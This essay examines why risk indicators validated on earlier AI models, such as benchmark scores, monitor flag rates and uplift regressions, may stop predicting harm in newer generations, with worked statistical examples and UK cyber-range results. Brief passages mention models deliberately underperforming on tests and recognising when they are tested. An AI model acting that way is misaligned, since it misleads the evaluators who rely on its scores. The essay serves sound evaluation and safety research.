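# Why validated risk indicators may fail to transfer across AI capability generations

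## What it means to validate an indicator on earlier models

A risk indicator for an AI system is a quantity that people measure before harm occurs to judge how likely it is. The most common kind is a test score. Another is the rate at which monitoring software flags a model's behaviour. Developers and regulators rely on indicators because the harms that worry them most, such as a large cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, are too serious to wait for and count afterwards. The outcome is the harm or misbehaviour that the indicator should predict. The indicator–risk relationship is the rule for converting a reading into a probability or rate of that outcome.

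Validation means checking that rule against observed outcomes, or against a close stand-in for them. These observations can come only from existing models. People then apply the rule to a newer model, which may differ in ability, training or use. The rule transfers if it stays accurate on the newer model. Otherwise, the earlier validation is misleading, even though the new score may look normal. The obvious remedy is re-validation, which means repeating the check after such a change, but this is often slow.

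### From a test score to a decision

Cybench, for example, is a public set of 40 hacking exercises in the style of security competitions. The property of interest is a model's skill at attacking computer systems. Nobody can observe that skill directly, so testers use the share of exercises the model solves as the indicator reading. Someone then has to judge the risk from that reading and use that judgement to make a decision about security or release.

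In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) illustrate this whole chain with numbers they describe as fictional. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must keep its security at level 3 of a published scale so that the chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year. They acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish with current methods.

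The hard part is getting from a benchmark result to an estimate of risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) attempts this with models of nine attack scenarios. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For one scenario, ransomware against small firms, nine security experts estimated how these factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a given benchmark task. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the question used in an earlier study of this type, which was how likely attackers are to complete a particular step of the attack, given an AI model that can solve a particular task. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty,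 followed by a group discussion and a second round.

The experts disagreed widely about the number of attackers and the size of the damage, and they disagreed more as the tasks got harder. One expert gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of difficulty, in effect treating the indicator as uninformative about that factor. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their mapping also records what experts believe, so the relationship still needs to be validated.

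They call the mappings "static, forward-looking", meaning that the same mapping should also work for later, stronger models. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, but they also estimated the risk from a model that could solve all of it, which no model had yet done. That estimate extrapolated beyond the observed scores, and only judgement supported it. Models soon approached a full score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the top score at about 93% and drops Cybench from its list of usable indicators, because a test can no longer separate models that nearly max it out.

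### Repeatable, accurate, predictive

People who call a test "validated" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is no evidence for the others.

Validating an indicator may mean showing that its score is repeatable, so that running the test again gives about the same number. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) reports an AI judge that scored clinical answers on 19 rheumatology cases twice. The two runs agreed at 0.83 on one scale and 0.77 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because a judge can make the same errors every time, this agreement doesn't show that the scores track harm to patients, a question the paper leaves to later stages of work.

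Validating an indicator may mean showing that the test measures what it is supposed to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes two standard threats to it. A test can leave out part of the skill, and scores can depend on something other than the skill. Cybench is exposed to both. Its exercises are self-contained, while a real intrusion runs through many phases and often begins by deceiving an employee. And if solutions have leaked into a model's training data, the score partly reflects memory. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists such contamination among the reasons why a high score needs interpretation.

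Or they may mean that the score predicts the outcome. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term predictive criterion validity for whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. A risk indicator is useful only if this claim holds, but it is the claim with the least evidence behind it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm. In one of their worked examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it failed roughly twice as often on the latter. Multiplying each failure rate by how often real users make such requests gives an estimated exposure of about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. The gap grows to about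 sixfold because users make the two kinds of request at different rates, which the benchmark does not measure.

Anterola and colleagues use the looser sense of "validated" in selecting risk indicators. Their three criteria are that an indicator should be unsaturated, relevant to the risk, and "community-validated", meaning that independent groups have replicated the results. Replication shows that results are repeatable, but a benchmark could meet all three criteria without anyone having compared its scores with an outcome.

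*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also stresses that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, never to the test alone. A claim that a benchmark is validated therefore needs to specify for which outcome and on which models.

### What counts as a generation

A capability generation is a group of models similar enough in ability and training that people normally treat evidence about one as evidence about the others. Depending on how this definition is applied, a generation might be a single release, all the models between two jumps in ability, or all the models that share a training method.

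The choice changes the numbers. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Each of the five models below could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Model | Release | Average steps (of 32) | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
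| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

If all five releases count as one generation, the completion rate is 8 in 55, or 15%, which describes none of them well. Splitting them at the first release to complete an attack gives rates of 0 in 35 for the earlier group and 8 in 20 for the later one. If every release is its own generation, each rate is based on only 10 or 15 attempts, because results from older releases can't be added. An analyst who defines generations more broadly gets more data, but some of it may be out of date. Splitting by training method would require information that isn't in the table, and it could put two models with identical scores in different generations.

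The dividing line in that example is also visible only in hindsight. In February 2026 an analyst had three models, none of which had completed an attack, and could reasonably have grouped the next release with them.

### Indicators in developers' safety frameworks

Developers already make decisions this way. Most of the large ones publish a safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required precautions. Campos and colleagues define a key risk indicator as a measurable proxy for risk, such as performance on a set of tasks, and a key control indicator as a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. The risk tolerance is the level of risk the developer commits not to exceed. Once the developer sets this tolerance and a threshold for the risk indicator, it can deduce the minimum standard for safeguards. That deduction depends on the relationship between the indicator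 and the risk. If the relationship shifts, safeguards that were sufficient may no longer be, even if the thresholds haven't changed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company commits to withholding a model that reaches High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. It reached that judgement within days, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments.

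Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by additional expected harm, while OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model can do. Both need evidence linking measured capability to harm, which neither definition provides. A harm threshold requires a measurement that shows when a model has reached it, and a capability threshold makes sense only if there is reason to think that harm begins at about that level.

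Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on giving quantitative thresholds for risk indicators, and many used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. None showed in advance that its pairs of thresholds would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. Google DeepMind came closest, scoring 50% for its reasoning connecting security levels to threats.

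OpenAI has published one of the few numbers available. Its threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Its only example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3.

These scores measure published commitments, so a company with careful internal practice and a terse document would score badly. The scores are also dated, because Stelling and colleagues read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The gap they found still matters for transfer, because nobody can test whether "meaningful uplift" means the same thing for a new model unless someone wrote down what it meant for the old one.

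### Predicting uplift from older models

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes centring safety testing on harmful capability uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model over existing tools such as web search. It measures uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where H is people's performance on a task unaided and HAI is their performance with the model. U is 1 if the model adds nothing and 5 if people do five times as well with it. For ethical reasons, the tasks are safe substitutes for harmful ones, so U is itself a proxy for the outcome.

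Measuring U takes trials with human participants, which can last months, while new models arrive much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a regression on older models, for which both uplift and benchmark scores are available. With the constant and the error term written out, it is:

U = β₀ + β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ + ε

Each BM is a benchmark score. Each β is a coefficient, estimated from the older models, that gives the change in uplift for a one-point change in that score when the other scores are held constant. The error term ε is the part of uplift that the benchmarks don't account for. For a "new minor model version", the developer would run only the benchmarks and use the scores to predict uplift. It would still run human trials as spot checks and when the prediction crosses a preset threshold.

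As an invented example, suppose a single benchmark is scored out of 100 and data from the older models give U = 1 + 0.02 × score. The predicted uplift is then 1.8 for a model scoring 40 and 2.2 for a model scoring 60.

The prediction is reliable only if the coefficients for the new model equal those for the old ones. One more point on the benchmark must still correspond to 0.02 more uplift. Factors in the error term, such as how readily the model refuses or how well users have learned to work with it, must not have changed in ways that the scores fail to reflect. The relationship must also remain linear as far as the new model's score. These assumptions may well be reasonable for a minor version of a familiar model, so the restriction to minor versions is sensible. But Vaccaro and colleagues place the proposal under the heading of assessment "across model generations", which is a much larger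 claim.

The alarm also has a weakness, because it depends on the formula's prediction. Suppose the developer orders a human trial whenever predicted uplift passes 3. A new model scores 60, and its true uplift is 3.5, but the formula still gives 2.2, so no trial follows. The alarm is least likely to sound when the coefficients have drifted so that the formula underestimates uplift, which leaves only the spot checks to catch the error.

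The data are also limited. Vaccaro and colleagues list the public trials in a nine-row table, and four of the rows have no uplift ratio. The best series on a single task, reconstructing a virus, has only three values, all from Anthropic, which are 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A regression with a constant and two benchmarks has three unknowns, so it would fit those three points exactly whatever the true relationship between the benchmarks and uplift. The measurements also vary between reports. Anthropic's report on Sonnet 3.7 gave an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, but a later report gave 1.5 for the same model.

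The proposal still has merit because its formula is explicit enough to be proven wrong, unlike a phrase such as "meaningful uplift."

### A change of level and a failure of transfer

A new model can be more dangerous even though an old indicator still works. In the invented example, the older model scored 40 and had an uplift of 1.8. If a new model scores 60 and a human trial finds an uplift of 2.2, this is a change of level, because risk is higher but still on the line relating score to uplift. If the trial finds 3.5, the line no longer fits, and the relationship has failed to transfer.

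The total change splits into two parts:

3.5 − 1.8 = (2.2 − 1.8) + (3.5 − 2.2) = 0.4 + 1.3

The 0.4 is the change of level, which the benchmark detected, and the 1.3 is the error from applying the old relationship to the new model. Transfer can also fail when the new model is safer than its predecessor. If the trial had found 1.4, the indicator would have overstated the new model's risk and led its users to take needless precautions.

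Real data rarely separate the two parts so cleanly. In the network-attack results, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, yet one completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and the other in 6. With average steps as the indicator, the same score went with a threefold difference in completion rate. But if the two models were equally capable, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six. An error like the 1.3 may also be partly noise from a small trial. Any error that remains after allowing for noise can arise because the same ability now produces a different score, because the same score now goes with a different risk, or because the new score lies beyond any the old models reached.

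## Three ways the relationship can fail

In symbols, the indicator–risk relationship is P(outcome | indicator, generation): the probability of the outcome, given the indicator reading and the generation a model belongs to. Developers estimate it on old models and then drop the generation, as if one rule covered every model. That is safe only if, for every reading s that the new models produce,

P(outcome | s, new) = P(outcome | s, old)

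An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a test measures some ability on a scale from 0 to 100, the outcome is that a model misbehaves during a task, and data from older models give this formula:

log-odds of misbehaviour = −8 + 0.06 × score

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of misbehaviour. Ten extra points multiply the odds by about 1.8. A score of 50 gives log-odds of −5, or a probability of 0.67%. Suppose the older models scored between 10 and 50, and the developer tolerates a risk of up to 0.67%, so it requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50.

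### A harmless change in scores

New models usually score differently from old ones. If only the scores change, the average risk can change, but the old formula still works. Suppose half of the older models scored 20 and half scored 40, for an average risk of 0.24%. If half of the next generation score 40 and half score 50, the average risk rises to 0.52%.

Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. They split the joint distribution of indicator and outcome into two factors:

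P(indicator, outcome) = P(indicator) × P(outcome | indicator)

Under covariate shift, only the first factor changes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the new inputs must lie within the range of the old ones. If both conditions hold, old estimates still apply.

Large movements in scores are common. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracked trust benchmarks across releases of open-source chat models and found that scores moved by an average of 8 percentage points between adjacent generations, compared with a baseline of about 2 points for random variation. Nearly half of the moves were downward. A change that large is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it isn't evidence that the indicator–risk relationship has changed.

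### Concept shift

Concept shift means that the same true indicator value corresponds to a different level of risk. Suppose the intercept in the formula rises from −8 to −6.5. A score of 50 now gives log-odds of −3.5, or a risk of 2.9%, more than four times the old figure. The old risk now occurs at a score of 25, the solution to −6.5 + 0.06 × score = −5. If the developer leaves the threshold at 50, models scoring between 25 and 50 will not get the extra safeguards even though their risk exceeds the developer's tolerance.

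The intercept can rise because misbehaviour becomes more common overall. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of misbehaviour at a given score are the sum of the overall log-odds and a term for how much more typical that score is of misbehaving models than of others. If only the overall log-odds change, the slope stays the same and the intercept moves. A rise of 1.5 means the overall odds are about 4.5 times higher. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and describes a correction that needs only the new overall rate.

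A change in slope is worse. If the slope fell from 0.06 to zero, the score would carry no information about risk, and moving the threshold wouldn't help. Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique, in which a new policy changes the behaviour behind the old estimates.

### Measurement shift

Under measurement shift, the same underlying property produces a different reading than it did before. Suppose a new model's true ability is 70 but it scores 50 on the test, perhaps because it holds back or because the test software handles its answers badly. The formula then estimates the risk at 0.67%, when the risk at the model's true ability is 2.2%.

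In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, by copying the original collection method. The same models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, so the drop came from the test. Recht and colleagues attributed it to subtle differences in how they had collected the images. The models' ranking stayed the same, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that rankings support firmer inferences than absolute scores do. But a risk threshold depends on the absolute score, so a stable ranking is of little help.

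Measurement shift and concept shift can produce the same data. If every reading r is 20 points too low, the true log-odds are −8 + 0.06 × (r + 20), which equals −6.8 + 0.06 × r. An analyst comparing readings with outcomes would find an intercept of −6.8 instead of −8. The analyst could tell that the old rule was wrong, but not whether the test was reading too low or models had become more dangerous at the same level of ability. The test needs repair in the first case, and the rule needs replacing in the second.

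### Extrapolation

Suppose the test still works and the formula still holds wherever anyone has checked it. A new model scores 80. The formula gives a risk of 3.9%, but no older model scored above 50, so no data support that number. A curve that follows the formula up to 50 and then goes flat would put the risk at 0.67%. If the slope doubles at 50, the risk is 20%. All three curves fit the old data equally well.

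The 3.9% might be correct, but nothing in the data favours it over the alternatives. The usual margin of error from a regression doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the straight line were correct. The cyber-risk estimates for a model able to solve all of Cybench had this weakness when Murray and colleagues made them.

The problems can also occur together. A model with a true ability of 80 but a measured ability of 60, in a generation with the higher intercept of −6.5, has a risk of 15%, while the old formula gives 1.2%.

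### Transportability

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, two computer scientists, developed a general theory of when a result from one population applies to another, a property they call transportability. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and they propose drawing the assumptions as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects.

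For a risk indicator, the simplest diagram has two arrows:

ability → score  
ability → misbehaviour

The score is informative about misbehaviour only because both depend on ability, not because it causes misbehaviour. To compare two generations, Pearl and Bareinboim would add a marker, S, to the causal diagram, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism might differ in the new generation. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both.

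An arrow from S into misbehaviour represents concept shift, and an arrow from S into score represents measurement shift. If the only arrow from S goes into ability, the new models differ from the old ones only in ability, and the link between ability and misbehaviour carries over. The link between score and misbehaviour also carries over if the test is precise, but it may not if the test is noisy. For example, a score of 50 in a generation that averages 70 often comes from a strong model that had a bad run, so it indicates more risk than the same score in a generation that averages 30. Extrapolation has no arrow because the diagram shows which mechanisms the generations share, not how much of each mechanism the old data cover.

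An analyst can't determine from scores alone where to draw the arrows in a causal diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York. The treatment's effect may depend on age, but the researchers have data only on language proficiency, which is correlated with age. Proficiency differs between the cities. The researchers have to adjust the result if that is because New Yorkers are older, but not if New Yorkers are the same age and learn languages earlier. The same data fit both explanations, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion". A test score is a proxy for ability, as language proficiency is a proxy for age.

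Applying the theory requires a lot of prior knowledge. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes the standard setting as one in which the two populations share one causal diagram and differ in a known subset of mechanisms. A developer with a new model may not know which mechanisms have changed. The diagram itself may also need a new arrow, for instance if the model can now recognise a test and this affects its score. The theory is still useful because developers must state their assumptions to use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that research on the inner workings of AI models has largely not adopted these tools, even though findings from one model often need to hold for others.

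### A bound on the error in a new domain

Learning theory approaches the problem without a causal diagram. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule from one setting can do in another. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, it is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is a yes-or-no rule, such as "expect misbehaviour if the score is above 50". S is the old setting (the source) and T is the new one (the target).

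- ε_T(h) is the rule's error rate on the new models, which the developer wants to know.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate on the old models, which the original validation measured.
- d(S, T) is the divergence, a measure of how different the two sets of inputs look to rules of this kind. An analyst can estimate it without any outcomes by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence.
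- λ is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single rule of this kind could achieve.

If the old error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4%, the rule is wrong on at most 19% of new cases. However, λ includes errors on the new models, so it depends on outcomes that the developer doesn't have. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) explains that λ is zero if one rule of the permitted kind is exactly right in both settings. If high scores used to go with misbehaviour and now go with good behaviour, λ is large, even if the scores look identical and the divergence is zero.

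Ben-David and colleagues focus on the divergence because they "expect the labeling function difference to be small in practice". That expectation is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter moved to a new user, because people mostly agree on what counts as spam. For a new generation of AI models, it is uncertain whether the difference is small.

The bound is also weak for this purpose because it limits average error, and dangerous outcomes are rare. Suppose every model scores 50, and concept shift raises the risk from 0.67% to 2.9%. A rule that never predicts misbehaviour is wrong for 2.9% of the new models, and the bound limits that rate to at most 4.3%. Both figures look reassuring, although the risk has more than quadrupled.

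### Measurement invariance

Social scientists have long had to check whether a questionnaire works the same way in two countries, or in two decades. They call this property measurement invariance. In the standard model, which Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) review in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, each item on the questionnaire follows an equation:

reading = intercept + loading × true level + error

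Invariance comes in degrees. Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same property in both groups, which isn't enough for any numerical comparison. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, where the loading is the amount by which the reading rises when the true level rises by one unit. It lets researchers compare how the property varies with something else, such as age. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers need it to compare the groups' average levels.

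In the invented example, a true 70 might read as 50 because the intercept fell by 20 or because the loading fell from 1 to about 0.71. If the intercept fell, comparisons within the new generation are still sound, because a 10-point score gap between two new models still corresponds to a 10-point gap in ability. If the loading fell, the same score gap corresponds to a gap of about 14 points in ability. A threshold inherited from older models needs scalar invariance, the most demanding of the three.

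Researchers can check part of this using test results alone. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for questions that favoured some model families over others at equal ability. They compared families such as Llama and Qwen, rather than successive generations, on five benchmarks. They rescored the models using the half of each benchmark that depended least on family. Overall rankings barely changed, but on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the cross-family pairs that had scored within one point of each other swapped places. With random halves, typically only 11% to 25% did. Small differences in score can therefore depend on which questions a benchmark includes.

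A check of this kind can find measurement shift that affects some questions more than others. It misses a shift that makes a model look equally weak on every question, because the results are then the same as those of a less able model. Psychometricians address this with anchor items, questions that stay on the test and whose properties analysts hold constant. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that ability estimates from the two versions of Hugging Face's public leaderboard are not comparable, and suggests that a partly shared benchmark could link them. Anchors can fail too, because a model that deliberately underperforms throughout a test will also do so on the anchor items. Detecting that takes a separate and better measurement of the same ability.

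### What only new outcomes can show

Indicator data alone can therefore show whether new scores fall inside the old range, how far their distribution has moved and whether individual questions have changed relative to one another, but not whether a given score still indicates the same level of risk.

Another invented example makes the difference concrete. In 1,000 runs of an older model, investigators found 100 cases of misbehaviour. A monitor had flagged 80 of those and also 90 of the 900 harmless runs. It flags 310 of the next model's 1,000 runs, and nobody has investigated them yet. At least three explanations fit:

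| Explanation | Runs with misbehaviour | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and unflagged runs are as risky as before (covariate shift) | 16% | 47% |
| The monitor catches and misfires at its old rates, but misbehaviour is more common (prior probability shift) | 30% | 77% |
| Misbehaviour is no more common, but the monitor misfires more (measurement shift) | 10% | 26% |

Another million unchecked runs would make the estimate of the 31% flag rate more precise but wouldn't help determine which of the three explanations is correct. Investigating 50 of the flagged runs would usually be enough to tell, since the expected number of correct flags among them is about 24, 39 or 13, depending on the explanation.

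Garg and colleagues proved the general version. They assume an analyst who knows everything about the old inputs and outcomes and everything about the new inputs. Even this analyst can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if a further assumption determines the new relationship between inputs and outcomes. Different assumptions give different answers, so no method works for every kind of shift. Statistical tests for a structural break in the relationship don't solve this problem, because they need outcomes from after the break.

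Despite this result, methods that don't use new outcomes can still be useful. Garg and colleagues built one that uses a classifier's own confidence to estimate its accuracy on new data. Across a range of datasets and shifts, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But their proof implies that it must fail on some shifts, and nobody can tell from the new inputs whether the current shift is one of them. For risk indicators, success on past shifts is reassuring only to the extent that the next generation changes in a similar way.

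Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculated how many new outcomes a check requires in a related problem. They study classifiers that may return several possible labels for a case and should include the correct one for, say, 90% of the cases in every class. Halving the error in the classifier's cut-offs takes about four times as many labelled cases. With two classes and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least 42 labelled cases of each class before the check can give any useful cut-off. If misbehaviour occurs in 0.67% of tasks, finding 42 cases of misbehaviour by random sampling would require investigating about 6,300 tasks.

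## How new capabilities change what an indicator means

When a new model can get past an obstacle that stopped every earlier one, its score on an existing test may barely change, even though the harm the test is meant to predict has become much more likely. This can happen even if the model doesn't deceive anyone and the testers make no mistakes.

### The limiting step

Suppose an attack has two steps. A model completes step A with probability 0.8 and, if it does, completes step B with probability 0.05, so the attack succeeds 4% of the time (0.8 × 0.05). The indicator tests only step A, so it reads 0.8. A later model is no better at step A but, after completing it, completes step B with probability 0.6. The indicator still reads 0.8, but the attack now succeeds 48% of the time. This is concept shift, because the test measures step A correctly for both models but the same score now corresponds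 to a higher risk.

An analyst relying on the old data would also underestimate how much the indicator matters. While B is at 0.05, raising A from 0.8 to 1 adds only one percentage point of risk, so the analyst might conclude that further progress on A is not a concern. With B at 0.6, the same improvement adds 12 points. To hold the risk at 4%, the developer would have to lower its threshold for A from 0.8 to about 0.07. Murray and colleagues also multiply several factors in their models of attack scenarios, so an outdated value for any one factor distorts the estimate.

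### How fast evidence of inability can expire

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to break into without human help. Anterola and colleagues compared five models on one of these, a 32-step simulation called The Last Ones. Its designers deliberately included a vulnerable route for models to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, nearly completes the simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

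The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route. The model starts without login credentials on a machine connected to the network and has to recover the stored form of an administrator's password. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12.

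Sol nearly completed the older network, The Last Ones, but failed completely on the new one. Its score on The Last Ones was so close to the maximum that its successors could not have scored much higher. In the invented example, step A corresponds to following a route that somebody planted, and step B to finding one that nobody did. A passage from the institute's technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), supports this reading. According to the passage, the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier networks.

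Sol may also have failed because of how it was tested. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute acknowledges Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The budget can change the result. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures. A failed test therefore shows only that a model could not do the task within a particular budget.

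The test conditions limit what the successes mean for real networks:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.
- Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- One set of Windows security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A misconfigured router gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended.

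These conditions probably made the network easier to break into. They explain much less of the difference between the models, since a badly configured router should have helped Sol as well.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, about four months after Sol's release. Nobody had certified anything based on Sol's failure, but any such certification would have been out of date by then. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

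More runs with Sol would not have helped predict how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform. Sol failed all 12 independent attempts, which rules out only success rates above about 22% at 95% confidence. With 120 failures in 120 attempts, that limit would fall to about 2.5%, but both limits apply only to Sol. Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which implies a success rate of at least 78% at the same confidence level.

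### Tests that run out of difficulty

The Last Ones had another weakness as an indicator by the summer of 2026, which was that the best models had nearly reached its maximum. Item difficulty explains why this matters. In the simplest statistical model of a test question, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

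A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. The table shows what this implies for an invented test of 100 questions, all of difficulty 0.

| Ability | Expected score | Gain from one more unit of ability | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 88% | 7 points | 3.2 points |
| 4 | 98% | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |

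At an ability of 0, one more unit of ability changes the score by more than four times the sampling error. At 4, it changes the score by less than the sampling error, so the test can no longer reliably separate two models one unit apart.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) defines a benchmark's validity as the weighted sum of each question's power to separate models. That power is greatest when the question's difficulty matches the ability of the best models, and it shrinks if the question has leaked into training data. Validity defined this way falls as the best models' ability rises above the difficulty of the questions, even if the test stays the same.

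Saturation damages a fitted indicator–risk relationship in several ways. One is that each point represents a larger gain in ability as scores approach the maximum. On the invented test, moving from 50% to 51% requires a gain of 0.04 units of ability, while moving from 98% to 99% requires 0.7, more than 17 times as much. If risk depends on ability, a coefficient estimated in the middle of the scale will badly understate the change in risk associated with a point near the top.

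The formula also limits how high the estimated risk can go. Under the earlier invented rule, log-odds = −8 + 0.06 × score, a perfect score of 100 gives a risk of 12%, which is the highest estimate any later model can receive, however capable it is.

A perfect score also indicates more risk in a stronger generation, as noisy scores generally do. In a generation with an average ability of 4, the average model gets all 100 questions right about one time in six, so a perfect score takes some luck. In a generation with an average ability of 6, the average model gets a perfect score nearly four times in five.

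Public benchmarks show the same compression. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found that the top five coding models scored within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, were spread over 9.1 points. Amin's line relating the two benchmarks across 34 models has a slope of 0.513, so a 1.3-point gap in coding would predict a gap of about 0.7 points in science. An analyst who had only the coding scores would have judged these models nearly equal.

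### Smooth progress and harder tests

A sceptic can reply, with good reason, that ability usually rises smoothly and that the surprises come from crude measurement. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps and a model completes each one independently with the same probability. As the success rate per step rises gradually from 90% to 97% to 99%, the success rate for the whole attack rises from 3% to 38% to 72%.

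The results from The Last Ones roughly fit this pattern. The average number of steps doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, with Opus 4.6 in between, but only Mythos Preview of the three ever completed the attack. Plotting steps therefore gave analysts some warning that plotting completed attacks did not. The step count also seems steadier. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports 3 complete attacks in 10 for Mythos Preview, while Anterola and colleagues report 6 in 10, but both report an average of 22 steps.

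The same reply applies to the limiting step. If the developer had also tested step B, it would have measured 0.05 and then 0.6, and the formula A × B would have been right both times. The relationship that failed did so because it left out B.

This is a good argument for measuring more steps, but it assumes that somebody can name the missing step in advance and build a test of it on which current models score above zero. The institute had no earlier rate of original security research to plot, because none of its networks had produced any. Thesis9 reports that it repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. The AI Security Institute also warned that the gap it had measured between frontier models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps. Broad capability indices also have trend breaks.

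Successful forecasts also need scrutiny. Amin fitted the line between coding and science scores to models released up to March 2026, and five later releases all fell inside its 95% prediction interval. But the interval extends 16.2 points above and below the line. For a model that scores 80 in coding, it runs from about 71 to beyond the maximum science score of 100, so most strong models would have fallen inside it. The line also relates one ability to another, which is easier than relating an ability to harm.

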